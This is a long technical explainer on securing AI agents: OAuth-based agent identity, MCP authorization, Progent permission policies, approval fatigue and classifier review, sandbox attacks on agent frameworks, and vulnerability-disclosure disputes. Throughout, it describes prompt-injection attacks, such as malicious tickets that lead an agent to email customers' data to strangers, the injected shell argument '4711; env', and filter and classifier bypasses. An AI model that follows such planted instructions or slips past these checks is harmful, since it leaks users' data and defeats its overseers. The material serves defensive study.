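The `sub` field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` identifies the agent. If a log keeps both, a reader can tell that the agent sent a message on Maria's behalf and that Maria didn't send it herself. If the agent passed the task to a second agent, the `act` field could contain another `act` field to preserve the chain. The `aud` field names the only server that should accept the token. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds, and the token expires 300 seconds after it is issued.

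The model is not involved in steps 1 to 4. It never needs to see the token because the program adds it to the call after the model makes its request. A malicious ticket therefore cannot make the model output the token, as long as the program keeps the token out of logs and tool output. An agent with an unrestricted shell might still find it on the machine.

The program still has to store one secret, either the token from step 4 or a refresh token that renews it, so that Maria does not have to log in again for every ticket. That token gives less access than the old key did, and Maria can revoke it without affecting other programs. The August post also recommends DPoP, a standard in which the program signs each request with a private key, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

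None of this stops a malicious ticket from making the agent email a stranger. The token would be valid, and the log would correctly name Maria and the agent. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, would let the token specify the customer's address as the only permitted recipient. The email server would have to enforce that restriction, and the shop's program, rather than the model, would have to choose the address.

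### MCP's authorization rules

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no authorization rules. Each developer decided how a server should recognise its clients, and a static key was the easiest choice.

The March 2025 revision of MCP introduced optional authorization rules, based on OAuth 2.1, for servers that clients reach over a network. Following them was a lot of work for developers who only wanted to publish an email tool, because their MCP server had to issue tokens as well as accept them. The server could, however, leave the login to another service.

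In June 2025 the MCP specification separated issuing tokens from checking them. An MCP server now only had to check tokens and tell clients which authorization server issued them. Clients had to state which MCP server a token was for, and servers had to reject tokens meant for anyone else. Servers also could not pass a client's token on to another service. Without these rules, a malicious weather server could try the token it received on an email server.

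The November 2025 revision made it easier for clients to start with few permissions. If a call needs more access than the current token provides, the server can name the missing permission, and the client can then ask the user for it. The revision also recommended a simpler way for clients to identify themselves to an authorization server they have never used.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), a NIST concept paper, described OAuth as MCP's primary method for authorizing agents. But the OAuth rules apply only to servers on a network. For a local server, such as one the shop starts with `npx`, the MCP specification recommends taking credentials from the environment instead. Users often set these credentials in the MCP configuration file. A local server can therefore follow the specification and still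 depend on a static key of the kind GitGuardian counts.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The concept paper proposes a project on agents. It comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The center requested comments on the paper until 2 April 2026. The project would cover how to identify an agent, authorize its actions, link the agent to the person who delegated those actions, and record what it did. It would also track where an agent's prompts and data came from, which could help a system determine whether to trust a requested action.

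Nearly all the standards under consideration already exist, including OAuth, SPIFFE, and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts. If the shop retired its support agent, SCIM could help remove the agent's identity from every connected service.

The paper leaves the hardest questions for the public to answer. One is how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Another concerns data that becomes sensitive only when an agent combines it. For example, an employee might be allowed to see each of two customer lists but not the result of matching them.

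The first phase would cover only agents inside an organisation, such as assistants for office work, security and software development. NIST would leave agents from untrusted outside sources, and possibly those that serve the public, for later. The shop's support agent reads messages from strangers, so it might not be covered until then.

The August post draws on the comments NIST received. Besides static keys and broad permissions, it warns against giving an agent a person's login, running it under a local user account and relying too much on human approval. It also mentions a risk in MCP's "elicitation" feature, which lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. A server could use it to ask for a password, though the MCP specification warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

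Fisher and Galluzzo regard these as old problems that existing standards can largely address. Some commenters on the post disagree. One objects that a system grants authorization at one moment, but the agent may then switch tools or delegate to another agent until nobody can tell whether it is still doing what the user intended. Another argues that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. The malicious ticket supports both objections, though neither justifies keeping static keys.

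There is also disagreement about whether existing identity systems are a suitable foundation. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) argues for a new framework in which agents carry decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials. The case for such a framework is strongest when agents from different companies work together and no common authority can vouch for them. Within a single company, one authorization server can vouch for them all. NIST is beginning with internal agents, so it avoids the situation where its approach is most open to doubt.

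*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on 27 October. Its subject was announced in the August post as the principles of identity and authorization that a durable agent system needs.

The example system itself will take longer. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk on 10 November, reports that the concept paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses and that the project was still at the planning stage. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that US federal agencies themselves had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

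## Least privilege, approval and sandboxing

Even with a short-lived token, the support agent can follow instructions in a malicious ticket and email the wrong person. To prevent this, the shop has to restrict what the agent can do with its legitimate access.

### A principle from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege.

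Three of their other principles also matter for agents. A system should deny access unless someone has granted it, check every access, and make its protections easy enough to use that people apply them correctly out of habit.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a protection system becomes much more complex when permissions change at a program's request while it runs. Agents often need such changes. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent only needs permission to find that email. The list asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the agent then needs permission to read the inbox and send a Slack message. One email in the inbox contains a planted instruction to forward everything to an outsider.

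When a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list, the agent receives the list as text in a tool's result. An attacker's planted instruction can arrive the same way, and following either one requires more access. Permissions broad enough for any task would not block the attack, but permissions based only on the user's request would stop the agent once it had read the list.

### Three kinds of control

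| | Permission rules | Human approval | Sandboxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The tool's name and arguments | Whatever the prompt shows the reviewer | The files, network addresses and other resources a process tries to use |
| Where it sits | In the harness, between the model and the tool | In the harness, which pauses until someone answers | In the operating system or a container, beneath the tool |
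| How it fails | The rules are wrong or too broad, or a harmful call satisfies them | The reviewer approves out of habit or misses the danger | The harm takes a permitted route, or the tool runs outside the sandbox |

The tracking number `4711; env` shows how the controls differ. A permission rule can block the call because the argument contains a semicolon. A staff member might or might not notice it. A sandbox would let the command run, but it could print only the keys that the sandbox contains. A sandbox does not prevent an email from going to the wrong person, because the connection to the email server looks the same whoever the recipient is.

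### How Progent's rules work

Progent checks each tool call before it runs. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments. Suppose the shop wraps its delivery script as a tool called `track_parcel`. While the agent handles a ticket from a customer named Lena, the policy could be:

```
allow track_parcel when { number match "^[A-Za-z0-9]+$" }
allow send_email   when { to == "lena@example.com" }
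```

Progent applies any "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks every call that matches neither. This policy would block both `4711; env` and an email to a stranger. By default, the agent receives an error message that gives the reason, so it can continue with the rest of its task. The check does not use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

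Writing a policy by hand for every task would be impractical, so Progent has a language model write the initial policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent gathers more information. After each tool call, the model first decides, without seeing the tool's result, whether the policy might need updating. It reads the result, which may contain an attack, only if an update might be needed, and then writes a new policy.

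A separate program then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change is a narrowing if the new policy P′ allows nothing that the old policy P did not. Progent checks this with Z3, a solver for logical formulas, and treats any other change as an expansion that requires approval. In the email example, adding the Slack tool is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack account, limiting messages to that account is a narrowing. Adding permission to forward the inbox would be another expansion, even if the planted instruction had led the model to propose it.

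The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval. But the solver cannot distinguish a necessary expansion from a malicious one, so the approver, which may be a person or a preset rule, must decide.

Progent also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, but the support agent's requests come from strangers. If a ticket asked for other customers' messages, the model might write an initial policy that allowed this, and there would be no earlier policy to compare it with. The shop would do better to write fixed rules, which Progent also supports, and have its own program fill in the customer's address.

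### Attack success and task completion

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with OpenAI's GPT-4o on two benchmarks. AgentDojo plants instructions in the content that agents read during banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and ASB covers ten other kinds of agent. Progent automatically approved every policy expansion to simulate a careless user, so the solver's check does not explain the low attack rates. Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the initial policy, which reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5% without updates.

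The rate fell to zero when a reviewer checked the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had little to check. However, the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never accept a malicious recipient.

Two later evaluations of Progent were less favourable. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks as a baseline for its own system, using the small open-weight model gemma-4-26B for both the agent and the policies. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to a coding agent that writes free-form shell commands.

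| Test | Attack success without Progent | With Progent | Effect on task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (Shi and colleagues) | 39.9% | 1.0% | 79.4% to 76.3% |
| ASB (Shi and colleagues) | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little change |
| AgentDojo banking (Yu and colleagues) | 46.5% | 5.6% | 79.2% to 62.5% |
| Coding agent (*INFUSE*) | Varies by model | No measurable reduction | Down 64–75% on three of four models |

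In the banking test, 12 of the 16 successful attacks on Progent came from two tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month", and in the other, to pay the bill in a particular file. Neither request named the recipient's account, so a policy based on the request could not restrict which account the agent could pay.

Yu and colleagues instead generate fixed rules from an organisation's written policy. One rule allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before. No attack in the banking test succeeded under these rules, and the agent completed 70.8% of the ordinary tasks. It completed fewer with Progent, but there were only 16 tasks and the difference was not statistically significant. The payment rule also blocked the legitimate payment for the bill in the file, because the account number appeared only there.

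Language models also make mistakes when they turn written policies into rules. One model turned the instruction to authenticate users before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the tools that perform the authentication. Yu and colleagues' automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline's policy and 13% of those for a retailer's.

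The coding agent's results were worse still, and for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attack success rose from 6.5% to 27.1% with Progent. The adaptation may be partly responsible, since Progent is meant for structured tool calls. But a shell is hard to restrict in any case. A short list of permitted commands keeps the agent from doing much of its work, and a longer one will probably include a program such as Python that can do almost anything. Rules on shell commands can also fail when the checker and the shell interpret the same text differently. Rules are much easier to write for a tool that does one job, such as `track_parcel`.

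Some attacks don't break any rule. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel, because booking either hotel requires the same permission. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent does not cover attacks on the agent's written answers and that its guarantees depend on correct policies.

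*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) recommends using strict rules as a filter, even if they block some legitimate work. Any call that passes is certain to comply with the policy, so people need to review only the calls that the filter stops.

### What people approve

Human approval is also an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that gives someone the opportunity to judge whether access is necessary. Agents have made these judgments far more frequent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a coding agent can ask a developer for dozens or hundreds of approvals a day.

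Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that people are careless. Anthropic tested this more directly by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replacing one permission prompt with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

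The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Low stakes are a less likely explanation for the decline over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command, or users may care more about it. Either way, users seem to pay more attention to a few questions about the overall task than to a long series of small ones.

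Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve shell commands in advance. Many of these rules are very broad.

Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", in which a second model (the classifier) reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had missed. The comparison does not include how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, so it does not show how much the classifier would interfere with legitimate work.

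Data from real use is consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate for Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% with no permission checks, so the result is weak evidence about the classifier. A reviewer had a clearer effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success rate of attacks fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test.

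Unlike human reviewers, a classifier does not get tired, but it can make mistakes, and attackers can look for them. In separate tests, Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Agents and operating systems

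A sandbox enforces its limits regardless of what the model outputs or the reviewer approves. Pirch and colleagues compare agents with operating systems, which have long had to run programs for users who cannot be fully trusted. They liken the language model to the untrusted user, the agent's runtime to the kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls access to resources), tools to requests to the kernel, and skills to programs.

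An operating system enforces its limits with higher privileges than the programs it runs. In the four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, however, the code that controls access to files has the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages, so an attacker who gains control of the message-processing code can often bypass the file access controls.

They tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three other agents: IronClaw, which runs many tools in separate sandboxes; Nanobot, which has a deliberately small codebase; and Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table gives the number of successful attacks on each agent, and the number of applicable attacks if fewer than 16.

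| Target of the attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface (2 attacks) | 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation of users and skills (5) | 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Protected files, settings and secrets (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Messages and web access (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and security audits (2) | 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11** |

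The sandboxes worked well for their intended purpose of protecting files, settings and secrets. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default, and all five attacks on these targets succeeded. Only two of fifteen succeeded against the other three agents. One of those three, Nanobot, also has its sandbox off by default, but Pirch and colleagues switched it on, as its documentation recommends.

NemoClaw's container protects the computer from the agent, but it does not separate users from one another, because everyone who writes to the agent uses the same program and the same stored text. In all four agents, one user could obtain a secret that another had shared. This result is more relevant to the shop, whose agent talks to many customers. All four agents could also be made to send messages to people outside the conversation.

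The main tests used an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B. With GPT-5.5, successful attacks fell from 16 to five on OpenClaw but only from seven to six on IronClaw. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on many of the attacks. The IronClaw results support this better than the OpenClaw results do. However, the researchers did little to adapt the OpenClaw attacks to GPT-5.5, so some of those that failed might have succeeded with more work.

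Pirch and colleagues consider sandboxing and filters on outgoing connections ready to use. Each of the four agents already has some of the protections it needs, so combining these protections would improve security without new research. Other ideas, such as giving each tool call only the text it needs, must be adapted. The hardest idea to transfer is the separation of data from executable code, which a model's prompt lacks.

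### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Most people keep a product's default settings, so those defaults determine how much of this protection they get. The table compares the documented defaults of two widely used coding agents and the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's framework for building agents.

| Product | What runs without asking a person | What is sandboxed | What the user or developer must add |
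|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team plans | Most actions, subject to the classifier | Nothing until the user turns on the shell sandbox | The sandbox, and rules for sensitive tools |
| Claude Code on Enterprise plans, and the Claude Agent SDK | Reading files | Nothing until someone turns on the shell sandbox | The sandbox and, in the SDK, a function that answers approval requests |
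| Codex on the user's own machine | Work inside the sandbox | Shell commands, usually limited to the project folder, with no network access | Network access and any extra folders |

The Claude Code entries follow Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Rules that deny an action apply in every mode, even the one that skips permission checks. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to approve any program, because they would let commands bypass the classifier. A project's settings file cannot turn on auto mode or the mode that skips checks. In a terminal session, however, it can select a mode that approves file edits and common file commands within the project folder. A downloaded repository can therefore loosen the permissions of someone who would otherwise start in manual mode.

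Codex starts with a sandbox instead. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes limits that the operating system enforces and a policy for when Codex must ask for approval. Under the "on-request" policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, letting a second agent answer these requests in place of the user does not widen the sandbox. Users can also turn off both the sandbox and the approval requests, which OpenAI calls "full access".

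The two products therefore fail differently. If Claude Code's classifier misses a dangerous command and the user has not enabled the sandbox, the command runs with the user's access. In Codex, a harmful command that needs no approval can still damage the project but cannot send its files anywhere while network access is off.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own configuration. Allowing all network access would remove much of the benefit, but a list of approved sites is a workable compromise. OpenAI uses such a list for its own staff, according to *Running Codex safely*, and requires approval for unfamiliar sites. Its settings also prevent employees from turning the sandbox off.

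Developers who use a general agent framework can add permission rules themselves. Progent comes with an add-on for LangChain and a wrapper for the OpenAI Agents SDK, each of which requires a few lines of code. It can also run as a proxy without any change to the agent, but then it doesn't check tools built into the agent.

Some evidence suggests that few projects set limits on their coding agents' permissions. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories and found that less than 1% declared permission boundaries, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflows. Madatha calls the result only indicative because it rests on 31 confirmed cases and a fragile parser. The study also concentrated on instructions and agent definitions, so it may have missed permissions in Claude Code, which keeps many of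 them in separate settings files.

### Limits outside the model

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reaches conclusions similar to those of Pirch and colleagues. It distinguishes the model and its harness, which can fail unpredictably, from the environment in which tools run. Conventional controls suit that environment well because limits on files, network connections and permitted actions still hold after an attacker has misled the model. The same prompt injection might do little harm in a tightly restricted agent but expose a company's data in one with broad access.

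CaMeL, one of the brief's examples, is a research design that turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Text in an email can then supply a value but cannot add a new step. The design also makes agents complete fewer tasks. Yu and colleagues cite reductions of 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. The brief favours combining strict limits with classifiers, because strict limits alone may leave an agent unable to do its job.

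The Frontier Model Forum also warns that approval prompts can create an "illusion of oversight" if people click through them, and Anthropic's experiment supports this concern.

For high-risk uses, the brief suggests that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The shop's agent has all three. It needs to read tickets and send replies, so it is best to limit its access to private data.

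This limit also closes a gap in the email rule. Suppose Lena is the attacker and her ticket asks for the last ten customers' messages. Her address is the permitted recipient, so the rule would let the email through. The shop can prevent this by having its program fetch only the records of the customer who wrote the ticket and by starting each ticket without memory of other customers' conversations, so that the agent has no one else's messages to send. Some legitimate requests would also fail, such as one from a customer who ordered with a personal email address but writes from a work account.

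The delivery script should run in a sandbox that can connect only to the parcel carrier and has no access to the email key. If the check on tracking numbers failed, an attacker might still obtain the carrier's key, which the script needs, but not the shop's other secrets.

With these limits in place, staff would not have to approve every routine reply and could instead review the exceptions, such as the customer with two addresses, where a person can add something that a rule cannot. If they also had to approve hundreds of ordinary delivery updates, they would be more likely to miss an important exception.

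The brief does not settle how far permissions can adapt to an agent's changing needs. It describes "adaptive least privilege", in which an agent receives access for one task and loses it immediately afterwards. This is inconvenient for recurring work, such as updating a calendar from the user's inbox every day, because the agent would need the same permissions each time. It suits the shop better, since every ticket is a separate task and the program already has the customer's identity.

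## Vulnerability reports and disputed security boundaries

The limits on the shop's agent hold only if the framework enforces them correctly. When someone finds that a framework does not, other users learn about it through a system of private reports and public records that predates agents. This system works well for ordinary coding mistakes. It works less well for harm that begins when a model follows instructions in a stranger's text, because maintainers and security researchers often disagree about whether this counts as a vulnerability.

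### From private report to scanner alert

CrewAI publishes a typical procedure for handling vulnerability reports. A researcher reports a flaw privately, so that attackers don't learn of it before a fix exists. The company promises to acknowledge the report within two business days and to give a substantive answer within ten. If it confirms the flaw, it publishes the fix and an advisory together, by default within 90 days, and gets a CVE number from GitHub.

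An advisory lists the affected versions, a severity rating and usually one or more classes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public classification of types of weakness. For example, CWE-78 covers untrusted text that ends up in an operating system command, as in the shop's delivery script. Dependency scanners don't flag a flaw that has no advisory.

Records of the same vulnerability can also contradict one another. MITRE's *SQL Injection in run-llama/llama_index* (2025) concerns a LlamaIndex component that runs database queries written by a model. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the model write a harmful query. The bug bounty platform huntr reserved the CVE number in December 2024, and the record became public in March 2025. OSV (2025) and *CVE-2024-12911* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, give 0.5.1 as the fixed version. Corgea's *LlamaIndex vulnerable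 to Creation of Temporary File in Directory with Insecure Permissions*, a copy of GitHub's advisory, gives 0.12.3. A scanner would therefore pass or flag version 0.12.0 depending on which record it used.

INCIBE classifies the flaw as SQL injection, while the title of GitHub's advisory describes an insecure temporary file. Only the written description mentions prompt injection, the attacker's entry point.

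### Familiar weaknesses in new software

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories that mention language models or related software, published between January 2025 and January 2026. The most common class of flaw was code injection, with 24 occurrences. Command injection and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data, which can run an attacker's code) had 22 each. About one in five of the flaws had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

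Shifat and colleagues found no new class of weakness specific to language models, which is good evidence that existing scanners and coding advice still apply. But the advisories used 99 CWE classes, and the most common appeared in only about 8% of the advisories. Counting existing labels also can't reveal a kind of flaw that CWE has no label for.

Two of the researchers read 100 advisories to see what the labels leave out, sampling from advisories for packages that implement or often support language model functions. They assigned each advisory to one or more of OWASP's risk categories for language model applications. Prompt injection applied to 18 advisories, excessive agency (too much autonomy or access) to 20, and both to 10. In one of those ten, an attacker's prompt influenced a tool's arguments, which the tool passed to a command.

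CWE accurately describes the last step of such an attack, which is the step a programmer has to fix. But it doesn't show whether a stranger's text can reach that step through a model. GitHub's advisories have no field for this, so the shop could not filter its alerts for flaws that a malicious ticket might trigger, and someone would have to read each description.

### Flaws with the model in the path

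*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) bases its LiLCVE dataset on this distinction. A vulnerability is "LLM-in-the-loop" if the model takes part in the attack, for instance by writing code that the program runs or by choosing a tool's arguments. An "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerability is in the surrounding software and can be exploited without the model. One example is a flaw in the Open WebUI chat interface that lets an attacker write files through an ordinary request.

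The researchers collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source AI components listed on huntr. Five of the researchers reconstructed the attacks by hand and kept 116 records. Of these, 41 involved the model and 75 were in the surrounding software. In 20 of the 41, the program ran code or expressions that the model had generated. Another seven involved database queries that the model had generated, and seven involved an agent's choice of tools or arguments. The rest arose when a program displayed or interpreted the model's output.

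Just over half of the 41 flaws (51.2%) are rated critical. Ma and colleagues conclude that these flaws are unusually severe, although their abstract and main text give different figures for the gap between them and the other 75. The high share of critical ratings is unsurprising because almost half the cases let an attacker run code.

Flaws that involve the model also seem harder to repair. Developers' patches for them changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for flaws in the surrounding software. When Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair agent and model on both kinds of flaw, an average of 25.8% of repairs succeeded for flaws that involve the model, about 11 percentage points lower than for the others.

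A flaw in LlamaIndex let an attacker have the model write an `ATTACH DATABASE` command, which creates a file. One repair agent blocked queries that contained dangerous words, so it also rejected harmless queries containing "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead configured the database to refuse the action, however the model phrased it.

### Security debt and the cost of repairs

*Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai et al., 2025) examines what developers do after someone reports a vulnerability. It covers 221 vulnerabilities in 50 popular open-source agent projects, including LangChain and MetaGPT. The sample draws on public bug reports as well as CVE records and advisories, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without ever publishing it in a vulnerability database.

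The most common cause, with 52 cases, was a tool that accepted the model's output as an argument without adequate checks. In another 10 cases, the program misinterpreted the output or displayed it unsafely, so 62 flaws in total depended on what the model produced. The three studies therefore give very different impressions of how often the model plays a part in a flaw.

| Study | Records | Model's part in the attack | Share |
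|---|---|---|---|
| Shifat and colleagues | 100 advisories for packages related to language models | Prompt injection in 18 | 18% |
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 records for AI components | In the loop in 41 | 1.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | 221 vulnerabilities in agent projects | Output needed in 62 | 28% |

Most of Ma and colleagues' records are unrelated to language models, so the low share among them is weak evidence about agents. Shen and colleagues' sample is closest to the shop's situation. Their own figure for "agent-specific" flaws is even higher, at 37.1%, because it includes flaws in loading prompts and documents.

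Developers addressed 60.2% of the vulnerabilities within 60 days, and the median time to a mitigation was 11 days. But they took no action on 62 vulnerabilities, and attackers could still exploit another 43 after the attempted repair, so 47.5% were not properly mitigated. Shen and colleagues count another 12 as mitigated, although users are protected only if they configure the software correctly. Counting those 12 as not properly mitigated would raise the share to 53%.

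The table lists the measures that developers took, sometimes several for one flaw, and the main cost of each.

| Measure | Vulnerabilities | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs or model output | 93 | Attackers bypass lists of forbidden items, and lists of permitted items remove useful functions |
| Rewrite the feature securely | 34 | More development work |
| Publish a warning | 25 | The flaw remains, and users must protect themselves |
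| Remove the feature | 13 | Users lose it |
| Move the code to an experimental package | 12 | The flaw may remain, without the developers' assurance |
| Isolate the code, for example in a container | 2 | One container per session is impractical for millions of users, and a container suits tasks that make no lasting changes |

These costs come from the researchers' reasoning and developers' comments, and nobody has measured them in money or lost functionality. The history of PALChain supports the first row. This LangChain component solved problems by running Python code that a model had written. After a researcher showed that it could run system commands, the developers blocked a list of dangerous functions. Researchers bypassed the list, the developers extended it, and researchers bypassed it again. A maintainer eventually acknowledged that such filtering could not guarantee safety, and LangChain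 moved the component to a package for experimental code.

Shen and colleagues recommend replacing general tools with narrower ones. A data analysis agent, for example, could have separate tools for fetching data, processing it and drawing charts instead of one that runs any code. Each tool would be easier to restrict, but the agent could no longer handle requests its developers had not foreseen.

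### What the security policies exclude

Many reports never reach the repair stage because the project's policy excludes them. The table compares three current policies.

| Project | Outside the policy | Still a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Prompt injection alone; developer-supplied code and integrations running as designed | Prompt injection that exploits a flaw in the framework's code |
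| CrewAI | General findings that a model can be "jailbroken", or made to ignore its rules | A defect specific to CrewAI |
| OpenClaw | Prompt injection alone; attacks between users who share an agent | A bypass of a login, policy, sandbox or other documented boundary |

The security policies of LangChain and OpenClaw also exclude some unsafe tool use from what they count as vulnerabilities. LangChain does not treat a developer's choice of integrations as a flaw in LangChain, but it accepts reports about its default behaviour. By default, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on the user's machine without approval, and its policy describes this as intentional. CrewAI's policy has no comparable exclusion for tools.

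LlamaIndex's policy also excludes prompt injection, according to Christopher Lusk's *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks*. Shen and colleagues quote a LlamaIndex developer as saying that SQL vulnerabilities generally don't qualify for a CVE number, but the flaw in the framework's query component received one.

OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks and other model safety problems. In March 2026, the company opened a separate bounty programme that accepts cases in which an outsider's text reliably hijacks a user's agent, even if they do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. An accepted report need not lead to a CVE or an alert.

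If a malicious message makes the agent run a command that its settings allow, OpenClaw's policy treats this as expected. But OpenClaw accepted a report that a misled model could change the settings themselves. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, the software protected a list of sensitive settings, but developers had added new settings without extending the list. The model could therefore cross a boundary that OpenClaw had promised to enforce. GitLab lists a similar advisory with medium severity.

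Older decisions about LangChain look less consistent. In 2024, the same researcher reported two ways to make an application send requests to addresses it should not reach. huntr lists the report about LangChain's request tools as "not applicable", while the one about a web research component earned $125 and a CVE number. The outcomes probably differed because LangChain excluded tools from its bounty programme at the time.

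### Who is responsible for an unsafe tool

Maintainers argue that the developer of an application chooses its tools and knows who will use it. A framework that offers a tool for running Python cannot distinguish the owner's requests from a stranger's. MetaGPT, which writes and tests software, may legitimately delete files if the user has asked for a cleanup program. A Langflow developer called even a sandbox inadequate and said that administrators must not let clients run code at all.

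The argument is convincing when a tool does what its documentation describes. Lusk at first disagreed when LangGraph's maintainers closed one of his reports as "by design", but later considered their position legitimate. PALChain also shows that an incomplete filter can be worse than a warning if developers mistake it for protection.

Critics reply that maintainers hold developers responsible for a choice that many developers never make. An unsafe default in a framework affects every application whose developer doesn't change it. Shen and colleagues doubt that users know enough to configure these settings safely.

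CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes a case that supports the critics. CrewAI's code interpreter normally ran Python in a Docker container. If Docker was unavailable, it silently switched to a weaker sandbox that an attacker could escape, so developers who chose isolation might not have received it. CrewAI initially pointed out that its documentation described the fallback, but acknowledged that users might expect the isolation to be enforced.

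The center notified CrewAI on 5 January 2026 and published its note on 30 March, when no complete patch was available. By 20 May, CrewAI had removed the code interpreter and advised developers to use external sandboxes. Lusk's audit had found no flaws in CrewAI, so a clean audit offers only limited reassurance that a framework is secure.

Excluding prompt injection can also hide differences between a framework's own components. Lusk planted instructions in a document and gave an agent two LlamaIndex tools for searching documents. The agent chose the wrong tool in 50–83% of the tests with explicit instructions when the search tool passed on the raw text, but the attack had no measurable effect when the search tool summarised the text first. The experiment was small and used a local model, and summarising is not a dependable defence. Still, a developer would want to know about the difference,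 which Lusk did not report as a vulnerability because the policy excluded prompt injection.

### One leaked inbox, three reports

Suppose a malicious ticket causes the support agent to email the last ten customers' messages to an outside address. The framework can require staff approval for each email, but this setting is off by default and the shop never turned it on. The shop's program also allows `send_email` to send to any address.

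A researcher could report this as a framework bug, arguing that a tool that can send data outside the program should not run unattended by default. If the maintainers agreed, they would change the default and publish an advisory, and scanners at other organizations would then flag the old version.

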